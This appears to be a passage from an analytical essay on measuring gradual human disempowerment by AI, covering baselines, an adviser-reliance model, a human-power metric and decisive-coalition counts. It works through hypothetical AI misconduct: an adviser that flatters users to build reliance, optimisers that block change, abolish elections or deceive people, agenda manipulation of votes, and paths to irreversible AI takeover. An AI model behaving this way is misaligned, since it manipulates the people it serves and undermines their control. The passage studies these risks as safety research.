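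The shortfall can also grow when nobody loses anything. Galtung accepts this, since the gap widens whether the potential rises or people's actual situation gets worse. If a new teaching method could open 16 occupations to a worker, but she still had only her original eight, her shortfall would be 1 bit. AI may quickly raise what is feasible, so people could appear increasingly disempowered while their options were increasing.

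This baseline requires the most knowledge. *Feasible Alternatives and Causal Analysis* argues that claims about what global justice demands in practice need premises about actual causal processes, and that existing arguments typically leave these premises out. For the worker, we would need to know why the six occupations closed and whether a particular reform would reopen them.

We would also need to know who could carry out the reform. In one of Patten's examples, everyone in a poor country would rise above a minimum if a rich country gave it special terms of trade, or if its own wealthy citizens supported domestic reforms. Patten uses the example to question whether the rich country is doing the harm. If a measure doesn't attribute the shortfall to anyone, the shortfall is the same whichever of them could have acted.

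"Best" also needs limits. A law that forced customers to keep buying what the six occupations produce would restore the worker's options in version C by taking away some of the customers' options. The analyst therefore has to consider everyone's options together and decide which ones matter. Galtung suggests relying on values that most people share, which would include literacy but not Christianity, and admits that this rule isn't satisfactory.

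### An adviser that people stop checking

Oberman's model of an AI adviser includes a fully specified index that combines an earlier state with the absence of AI. The person's reliance ε, the share of the time that they follow the advice, changes from one round to the next:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here m_t is the adviser's message, η(m_t) is how much that kind of message builds reliance (flattery builds a lot), and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε_t slows the growth of reliance as it approaches 1. If η is 0.1 in every round and δ is 0, reliance goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.19 and approaches 1. If δ is 0.05 instead, reliance levels off at two-thirds.

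The adviser can have a reason to build reliance without any plan to take control. Oberman assumes the adviser's reward is the user's approval, and that users who rely on it more rate the same answer more highly. A flattering message is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval now but raises it in every later round. In one numerical example, flattery is worthwhile if the adviser's discount rate γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0.55, the adviser flatters the user twice and stops when reliance reaches 0.19. With γ = 0.99, it continues until reliance is about 0.99. A safety check at launch would miss this, because reliance starts at zero and no single message raises it much.

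Oberman proves that as reliance ε grows, what the person can guarantee never rises, whatever her goal. The worker who values only one occupation, for instance, can be sure of spending only a share 1 − ε of her time in it. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do alone, and that the person's independent choices don't draw on the advice. It therefore doesn't cover a driver who hears a recommended turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and works out a third route.

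The index of disempowerment at time t is

$$\text{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V_t].$$

The first term is the most that the person could have attained for their original goal u₀, starting from their original state x₀, without the adviser. V_t is what they can attain for the same goal from time t on, given how the adviser actually behaves. Oberman splits the difference into three parts:

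- *Displacement* is how much worse the person's circumstances have become.
- The *channel term* is how much of what they could attain alone in their present circumstances they can no longer guarantee.
- A *benevolence credit*, which lowers the index, is how much better the adviser treats them than it might.

Suppose our worker wants only one occupation, and staying in it forever is worth 1. If her reliance is 0.19 and nothing else has changed, the channel term is 0.19. If the adviser always recommends the occupation she wants, the credit is also 0.19 and the index is zero, although she can still guarantee only 0.81. Anyone monitoring her dependence needs the channel term as well as the index.

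The index can also include losses that have nothing to do with the adviser. Suppose demand for her occupation will disappear in ten years whatever anyone does. With γ = 0.95, her prospects are worth 0.40 at the start and nothing after that demand disappears. The index is then 0.40 even if she has never followed any advice. This doesn't happen in Oberman's examples, where circumstances change only through the adviser.

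The model holds the person's unassisted skill fixed. Oberman acknowledges that in reality skill decays with disuse, and that the index leaves this loss out. Suppose a driver relies on an adviser for 19 per cent of her journeys, and after a year she can plan only 60 per cent of the routes she once could alone. In the model, she can still guarantee 0.81 of what she originally could. In fact she can guarantee only 0.81 × 0.6, or about 0.49, so she has lost about 0.51 instead of 0.19.

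Updating the reference to her present skill would hide even more, because she would appear to have lost only 0.11. It seems better to keep her original skill as the reference and use her present skill to calculate what she can do now, though that would again count any decline from ageing. The fixed goal causes a similar problem, since someone who has happily taken up a new goal would still be scored on the old one.

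### Misfortune, and what people could remedy

People who think of disempowerment as something that agents do to one another will object that these baselines count bad luck. An earlier state and a fixed minimum do, since both give a worker whose six occupations disappear in a flood the same score as one whom a firm has shut out. Comparing with a world without AI avoids this, but only by ignoring version C. A defender of the best feasible arrangement can reply that this baseline counts only what people could remedy. Hayward also makes this one of the conditions for calling a constraint political.

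This reply answers only part of the objection. Hayward also requires a constraint to have a social origin, whereas the feasible baseline would include flood damage that people could repair. Someone could still insist that the flood was a misfortune.

But the distinction between misfortune and injustice isn't very stable. The political theorist Judith Shklar argued in *The Faces of Injustice* that where people draw it often depends on technology and ideology. *Injustice and the Victim's Voice* (Yack 1991), a review of the book, discusses an earthquake, which is a misfortune but also an injustice to victims whom less complacent officials could have protected. Shklar calls the failure to prevent such harm *passive injustice*. We can't know exactly which harms were preventable, so these judgements remain open to revision, and victims and officials tend to make them differently. Yack notes that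 powerful groups have an interest in playing down passive injustice, because taking it seriously would put more demands on them. A regulator therefore shouldn't rely on the ten firms to estimate what was feasible.

Patten objects that under a baseline like Pogge's, failing to help the poor counts as harming them. This is a good objection to using the baseline to accuse someone. It has less force if we use the baseline only to calculate a number, without assigning blame, although calling that number "disempowerment" might still suggest that someone is to blame.

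Counting only what people can remedy makes the shortfall zero when they are permanently disempowered, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking realistic means to restore it. The shortfall is zero because no better arrangement is feasible. If the six occupations stayed closed and people lost every way of reopening them, the worker's shortfall in version A would fall from 2 bits to zero, as if she had recovered. To avoid this, the analyst has to fix the set of feasible arrangements at a date when people could still act.

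### An indicator or a target

A statistics office could publish the average loss of options each year, much as it publishes the unemployment rate. People could then look for the causes without first agreeing on a culprit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, similarly found that conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time in user feedback data, though the reasons remain uncertain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that long-term studies or methods like time-series forecasting might detect gradual disempowerment before its worst effects occur.

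For monitoring, a baseline that includes some ageing or natural change does little harm, because someone can investigate and correct for it. Using two baselines helps. A loss of 2 bits compared with an earlier state could come from any version of the example, but if there is no loss compared with a world without AI, the case probably resembles version C.

The same number becomes dangerous when a system that can act on the world optimizes it. In 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for keeping future tasks possible. The agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode without an inaction baseline and never with one. With an approximate method that can handle larger environments, it interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

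They also give a small example that shows how easily this motive arises. The world is in an old state and will change permanently to a new one unless the agent prevents it. While the world is in the old state, both states can still be reached, so keeping it there preserves more options. Let F_old and F_new be the probabilities that a future task will require each state. The agent gains by blocking the change if

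$$F_{\text{old}} > (1-\gamma)\,F_{\text{new}}.$$

With γ = 0.99, it has this motive unless a task is at least a hundred times as likely to require the new state as the old one.

A system trained to keep people's options up would have different motives under each baseline:

- With an earlier state, it would gain by stopping customers from changing their habits, and by stopping people from giving up options willingly.
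- With a world without AI, it could ignore the shift in version C, but it would gain by keeping people from adopting AI tools that they like.
- With a fixed minimum, it would have no motive to interfere while everyone was safely above the minimum. It might still stop someone from committing to a single vocation.
- With the best feasible arrangement, it would have a reason to reorganise society. If it could influence the estimate, it might instead persuade people that nothing better was possible.

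### Limits that systems share

A regulator could protect the worker by limiting what the systems do in total, without training any of them to preserve her options. In version B, the regulator could issue five permits to automate hiring. The worker would keep her 3 bits, and no system would have a reason to control what customers buy, because their purchases wouldn't affect the number of permits.

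This works because the limit applies to the firms' own actions. A shared limit on outcomes is riskier. Suppose AI systems together may not take more than 1 bit from the worker compared with a world without them. They would have no reason to prevent a shift in demand that would have happened anyway. But if customers turned to cheaper goods that AI had made possible, and occupations closed as a result, that loss would count toward the limit, and the systems would have a reason to steer customers away from those goods. So the rule leaves people's choices alone only if they would have made the same choices without AI. Limiting actions avoids this problem, but the regulator has to know in advance which actions matter and how many are too many.

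For a single adviser, Oberman considers a cap on reliance that the conversation can't change. If reliance never exceeds ε̄, the channel term is at most ε̄/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and a cap of 5 per cent, the bound is 5 out of a possible 10. It is loose because one piece of bad advice can affect everything that follows. With γ = 0.99, it guarantees nothing unless the cap is below 1 per cent. A cap also doesn't stop the person's circumstances from getting worse. If they have a 1 per cent chance in each round of following advice into a state they can't leave, they have a 63 per cent chance of having done so after 100 rounds.

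Shortening the relationship instead removes the adviser's motive to build reliance. In another of Oberman's examples, an adviser whose influence resets to zero every 15 rounds never gains by building reliance, but one whose influence resets every 16 rounds does. Shortening the relationship doesn't require the adviser to care about the user's options, so it gives the adviser no reason to manage the user's choices. But it loses the benefits of an assistant that remembers people.

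Neither safeguard was designed for many advisers at once. If ten advisers each guided a different tenth of someone's decisions, each would comply with a 10 per cent cap, but together they would guide every decision. A cap on the total would prevent this if someone could add up people's reliance across competing companies. Oberman also points out that the people who run an institution that enforces a cap use AI themselves, so their advisers might influence how they enforce it.

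## What groups can do that no member can do alone

Suppose demand shifts, as in version C, and 1,000 workers lose the same six occupations. A public programme then offers 100 retraining places. An analyst who scores the workers one at a time, assuming in each case that the other 999 won't apply, will conclude that all 1,000 have gained an option, even though only 100 can use it.

People can do things together that none of them could do alone, such as winning a strike or voting out a government. They can lose these abilities while each person's own options hardly change, so a measure that looks only at individual options can miss the loss. Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about whole societies, so measuring it requires some account of what people can do together.

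### From one goal to a whole population

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham start with one goal of one person and work up to a score for everyone. A goal is a set of states, and a person attains it when the world enters one of them. If person h pursues goal g from state s, her *goal-attainment capability* is

$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^{g}(s')\big] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

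where s′ is the next state. If the process ends before she attains the goal, her capability is 0. So C is the probability that she will attain the goal, reduced by a factor γ_h for each step she has to wait. The calculation uses a model of how people behave, mistakes included, and doesn't assume that she knows the best policy.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of their capability measure from axioms. A person's capability must be zero exactly when her goal is out of reach, and below 1 until she attains it. Before then, it can depend only on the probabilities of its possible values at the next step, and it must rise when those values rise. These conditions and an independence condition from decision theory still allow a family of formulas. They choose the simplest and call this a pragmatic choice. Another axiom, C1, requires the calculation to average over all the goals that other people might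 have, which matters a great deal for groups.

A person's power combines her capabilities for all her possible goals:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The sum comes from requiring that unattainable goals add nothing to power, and that goals a person can attain equally well in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher. The logarithm makes power add up across independent areas of life. Heitzig and Potham require the exponent ζ to be greater than 1 to reward reliability, so that choosing between two certain outcomes gives more power than choosing between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, which they favour, someone who can bring about any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power, and someone who gets one of the k at random whatever she does has −log₂ k.

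For a worker who never makes mistakes, this measure gives the same values as empowerment, 3 bits with eight occupations and 1 bit with two. But suppose she finds the right application form 51 per cent of the time when there are eight occupations and 88 per cent of the time when there are two. Her power then falls by less, from 1.08 bits to 0.63, because she already couldn't make full use of eight options.

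The last stage combines everyone's power:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

The parameter ξ sets how strongly P favours the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate of 2 bits, but if one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the aggregate is only 0.91. Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1 for an earlier version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. With that value, if someone loses their last choice between two options, no gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for it.

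P is a level measure with many affected agents and no charged agent.

### Individualism as an axiom

Several axioms determine the form of P. For instance, exchanging two people's scores must not change P, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise it. The most important one here is P0, which Heitzig and Potham call "Individualism". It requires P to depend only on the individual powers I_h.

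The claim that individuals' separate power scores determine what they can do together is stronger than methodological individualism. Someone can accept that only individuals act and still reject that claim, because what a group can do depends on the rule that turns everyone's actions into an outcome, and the individual scores contain only part of the information in that rule.

Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in a footnote, which is to define the *collective power* of any group by how well it can attain collective goals, and then base P on the powers of all groups. They don't develop the idea, and they say they did not investigate people's ability to affect one another's capabilities and power. So P0 seems to be a simplification rather than a considered view that groups have no power of their own, but it is still worth finding out what it leaves out.

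### Ten people and one key

In 1983, the philosopher G. A. Cohen described a test case in which ten people are in a locked room with one key, which will let only one of them out. Each is free to leave as long as the others don't try to. Collectively they are unfree, because at least nine will stay behind whatever happens.

Cohen had wage labour in mind. A worker can escape it, perhaps by opening a shop, but only because most workers don't do the same. The philosopher George Brenkert challenged the claim that each worker is free to leave. Cohen (1985) defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, arguing that there were more routes out than workers trying to take them.

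If the other nine stay put, each person in the room has two certain outcomes, staying or leaving, which is 1 bit. The group has 11 possible joint outcomes, since either nobody leaves or one of the ten does, so it has log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. Adding up the ten individual scores gives 10 bits, which would be correct only if all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of people leaving and staying were possible.

P0 doesn't lead to this mistake, because C1 doesn't let the analyst assume that everyone else stays put. Suppose that each person's possible goals are to leave and to stay, that people try to leave if and only if they want to, and that chance picks one person if several try. Averaging over the others' goals means that each of them tries with probability 1/2. If K is the number of others who try, a person who wants to leave succeeds with probability

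$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{1+K}\Big]=\frac{1-2^{-10}}{5}\approx 0.20.$$

She can still stay, so her power is log₂(1 + 0.20²), or about 0.06 bits instead of 1. The individual scores reflect the crowding, and they would also reflect it for the 1,000 workers, who each have about a 0.20 chance of a place if half of the others apply.

This works only if the measure averages over goals that people *might* have. If only 5 per cent of the others actually wanted to leave, using that figure would put her chance at 0.80 and her power at 0.72 bits. Using people's actual goals would make a crowded exit look less crowded after most of them had given up on it, as with workers who stop applying to closed occupations.

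P0 fails a slightly different test, in which the single key is replaced by ten doors, one for each person, and each door jams four times out of five when someone tries it. Everyone who wants to leave still has a 0.20 chance, so the individual powers, and therefore P, are almost unchanged. But the group can no longer guarantee that a particular member gets out. If one person fell ill in the room with the key, the other nine could hold back and she would be certain to leave, but with the doors no agreement can raise her chance above 0.20. The empowerment of the group as a whole falls from 3.46 bits with the key to about 1.1 with the doors.

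The doors also have an advantage, since several people might get out. It is debatable whether the ten are better off overall, but they have less control over who leaves, and no measure that satisfies P0 and starts from these individual scores can reflect that.

### A million voters and a machine

In a large election, the gap between individual and collective control is much wider. Suppose 1,000,001 people choose between policies X and Y by majority vote. Each person votes for the policy she wants, and everyone else is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. Then a machine takes over and picks one of the policies at random.

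One vote makes a difference only if the other 2j = 1,000,000 votes split evenly. The probability of that is

$$\binom{2j}{j}\frac{1}{2^{2j}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi j}}\approx 0.0008.$$

If the other voters don't split evenly, a voter has a 1/2 chance of being on the winning side. Her chance of getting the policy she wants is therefore 1/2 + 0.0008/2, or 0.5004. With the machine, it is 0.5, so she has lost 0.0004. The electorate as a whole could have brought about either policy, which is 1 bit of control, and it now has none.

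The table compares the vote with this machine and with another machine that always picks X. The calculations use ζ = 2 and no discounting, with the two policies as the only goals.

| | Majority vote | Machine picks at random | Machine always picks X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voter's average chance of getting her policy | 0.5004 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A voter's power (bits) | −0.998 | −1 | 0 |
| The electorate's collective power (bits) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
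| The electorate's empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the random machine takes over, each voter's power falls by about 0.002 bits. With ξ = 1, P falls by the same amount. For N people with equal power, P is their common score minus log₂ N, so if each person loses the same amount of power, P falls by only that amount, however large N is.

Adding up the individual losses doesn't give the collective loss either. The voters' separate empowerments sum to about 0.46 bits, and this total is nearly the same for any large electorate. Adding up each voter's chance of getting the policy they want shows that the vote satisfies about 399 more people, on average, than the machine does. That is so few out of a million that someone might mistakenly conclude that elections hardly matter.

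The number is so small because people's preferences are independent coin tosses in this example. Real preferences have common causes. Suppose instead that the share of people who favour X is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A typical person gets the policy she wants 75 per cent of the time with a vote, compared with 50 per cent with the machine. But the chance that her own vote breaks a tie is one in a million, and her capability under the vote, calculated as C1 requires, is 0.5000005. The more people have in common, the more they lose when the machine replaces the vote, and the less of that loss appears in their individual scores. Barry would call nearly all of it a loss of luck, because each voter was getting her way through other people's votes.

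The last column of the table shows a more troubling case, in which the machine always picks X. A voter is then certain to attain one of her two possible goals and certain to miss the other, so her power is 0 bits, almost a full bit *more* than she had with a vote. In this example, an AI system that maximised P would therefore have a reason to abolish elections and impose a fixed policy. The same would happen for any ζ above about 1.001, and the axioms require ζ to exceed 1. Imposing a fixed policy does not empower the electorate, although rewarding predictability makes some sense because people can plan around a policy they know is coming. Heitzig and Potham ask for thorough, independent attempts to find flaws in their approach.

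Their footnote suggests a fix. If we score the electorate as a group whose possible goals are X and Y, its collective power falls from 1 bit to −1 bit with the random machine and to 0 with the fixed one. If we instead added the electorate to the population as one more member and left the formula for P unchanged, the random machine would lower P by only about a millionth of a bit more than before, because the new term would be one among a million others. It therefore seems better to report the electorate's score separately.

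### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, starts with groups. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement settles a choice whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

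Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions
- the size of the minimal ones
- the composition of the minimal ones, including how many of their members are human

When the voters choose the policy, any group of 500,001 or more of them is decisive. The minimal coalitions have exactly 500,001 members, all human, and their number has more than 300,000 digits. After the machine takes over, no group of voters is decisive, so even a unanimous electorate can't be sure of getting its way. All three metrics change completely, although each voter's chance of getting her policy falls by only 0.0004.

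The model also has a *terminal state*, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Whether the voters have reached it depends on whether we count the machine as a participant. If the machine has preferences and always gets its way, it is a coalition of one that decides everything. If it is only a randomising device, nobody is decisive for anything, so there is no minimal coalition and no terminal state, although the voters have lost just as much. Using the model to find agentless disempowerment therefore also requires looking for choices that no coalition can settle.

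The definition doesn't mention AI, so an absolute monarchy would qualify too. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why an end state with AI systems in control might be irreversible. The systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complicated and expensive. These are good reasons, but they don't follow from the mathematics of coalitions. Absolute monarchs have lost their thrones because their subjects could do things that weren't in the constitution. Anyone forecasting that AI control would be permanent has to consider whether people could still do such things.

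### How AI systems could change who decides

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI could reduce people's collective agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer humans take part in decisions. If only 100,001 of the voters keep their votes, the minimal coalitions shrink from 500,001 members to 50,001, all still human.

In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems join the groups that decide. If a million of them get votes alongside the 1,000,001 people, a majority is 1,000,001 votes. People can outvote the AI systems only if all 1,000,001 people agree, whereas the AI systems need just one human ally. The minimal coalitions have roughly doubled in size. So the size metric can go down or up when people lose control, and it means little unless we know who the members are.

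With *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, because people never learn about the options a system has left out. Suppose the electorate could have enacted any of eight policies, and an AI system now puts only two on the ballot. Any 500,001 voters are still decisive between those two, but the electorate's empowerment has fallen from 3 bits to 1, as the worker's did when her occupations closed.

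An agenda setter doesn't even have to hide anything. Imagine three policies and an electorate divided into equal thirds with these rankings:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | X | Y | Z |
| Two | Y | Z | X |
| Three | Z | X | Y |

If two-thirds of people prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X, an AI system that schedules the votes can make any of the three win. To make X win, it can schedule a vote between Y and Z, which Y wins, and then put Y against X. To make Y win, it can start with X against Z, and to make Z win, with X against Y. A human majority decides every vote, and the system casts none. Counting the decisive coalitions for each vote separately would show no change.

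The system's influence has limits. A policy that would beat each of the others wins in any order, as long as it is on the ballot and people vote for what they prefer. But nobody could be sure from the results alone whether the outcome was due to voters' preferences or the order of the votes.

### Requiring people to take part

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. A regulator could apply such a requirement without finding a culprit or imagining a world without AI. The same is true of a minimum number of options, but a requirement for human presence applies directly to people's say over institutions.

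The effect of requiring humans in every decisive coalition depends heavily on how many are required. With a million AI voters, every decisive coalition already includes at least one human, so a rule requiring "a human in the loop" would change nothing. A rule that every minimal decisive coalition must be at least half human would allow only about one AI vote for every three human votes.

Even a strict threshold counts people who are present, whether or not they use their own judgement. If every member of a human committee approves whatever an AI system recommends, the committee meets the threshold, but the system effectively decides. RAND's interview suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how widely each system's authority extends. A low override rate is hard to interpret, because people may be deferring to the system or the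 system may nearly always be right. A regulator could learn more by giving the committee some deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many it rejects.

RAND is developing "agency audits", which governments and companies could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. I think people with the relevant skills would matter most in such a test, and an organisation that has let them go can't quickly replace them.

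### Which groups to include

Ten people can form 1,023 groups, counting each individual as a group. A million people can form more than anyone could list, and most would be arbitrary, such as everyone whose telephone number ends in 7. To measure collective power, someone has to choose which groups to include and what goals to give them.

A measure that includes only individuals and the whole electorate misses the groups in between, which can have a lot of influence. If 1,000 voters, a thousandth of the electorate, act as a bloc and everyone else votes at random, the bloc gets the policy it wants about 84 per cent of the time. The random machine would reduce that to 50 per cent. But if the rest of the electorate is sure to favour X by 20,000 votes, the bloc can't change the outcome.

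Such figures therefore depend on what we assume about everyone else. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) studies the probability that some coalition of a given size could influence the result of a large election. In its model, one adversary chooses the worst-case distribution of votes and another can alter a limited portion of the votes. Such bounds are more useful than my coin-toss figures for showing how large a group would have to be, but they don't establish whether anyone should care about that group.

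A reasonable rule would be to choose groups that already share an institution or a stake in the outcome, such as the voters in a district, the members of a union, or the people who do a certain job. The analyst should choose them before looking at the results. Otherwise, someone who wanted to report a loss could search until they found a group that had suffered one, and a company could pick only groups that hadn't.

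### Whether a crowd has power at all

Pettit would object that an unorganised crowd has no collective power to lose. The ten people in Cohen's room control who leaves only if they can agree on someone and keep to the agreement. If they can't talk or don't trust one another, the 3.46 bits measure only the power they would have if they organised.

This objection is stronger against the room than against the election. A coalition can be decisive even if its members have never met, as long as they all vote for the same policy. If 600,000 people want X, they get it without a plan or a leader, because counting the votes combines their separate choices without any agreement among them. So an electorate can control an outcome without being an agent in Pettit's sense, and abolishing the vote takes that control away.

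In a strike or boycott, nobody counts the people who would join if enough others did, so they have to find one another first. An analyst could calculate what they can do separately and what they could do with perfect coordination. The difference would be the most they could gain by organising.

Neither figure would show a loss of the ability to organise. Suppose workers who used to share a canteen now work alone with AI assistants and no longer know what their colleagues think. They could still achieve as much as before with perfect coordination or with none, but they are less likely to coordinate. To measure this loss, an analyst would have to model how people communicate and form expectations about one another. Heitzig and Potham include such expectations in their model of human behaviour, but acknowledge that a system maximising their measure might deceive people about how others will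 behave if false beliefs helped people attain their goals. A group that succeeds only because an AI system has misled its members doesn't seem to have gained much power.

### Why the coalitions changed

Like other level measures, coalition counts can show that voters no longer decide, but not how that happened. The same coalitions would be decisive whether a company had taken over the vote count, voters had chosen the machine in a referendum, or turnout had fallen until officials stopped holding elections.

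If 600,000 people voted for the machine in that referendum, it had more votes than it needed, and no single vote changed the result. A Shapley division would give each of those voters an equal, tiny share of the responsibility. That wouldn't help much in deciding what to do next, and I doubt many of them would think they had taken anything from anyone.

The counts also give every choice equal weight, however little depends on it. An electorate might keep all its votes while the important decisions moved to markets, companies or automated systems that nobody votes on. The number of decisive coalitions for the remaining choices, and the share of humans in them, would not change. This parallels the worker's employee profiles and is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. To detect the loss, an analyst would have to list the decisions that mattered at the start and check each year who could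 still settle each of them.
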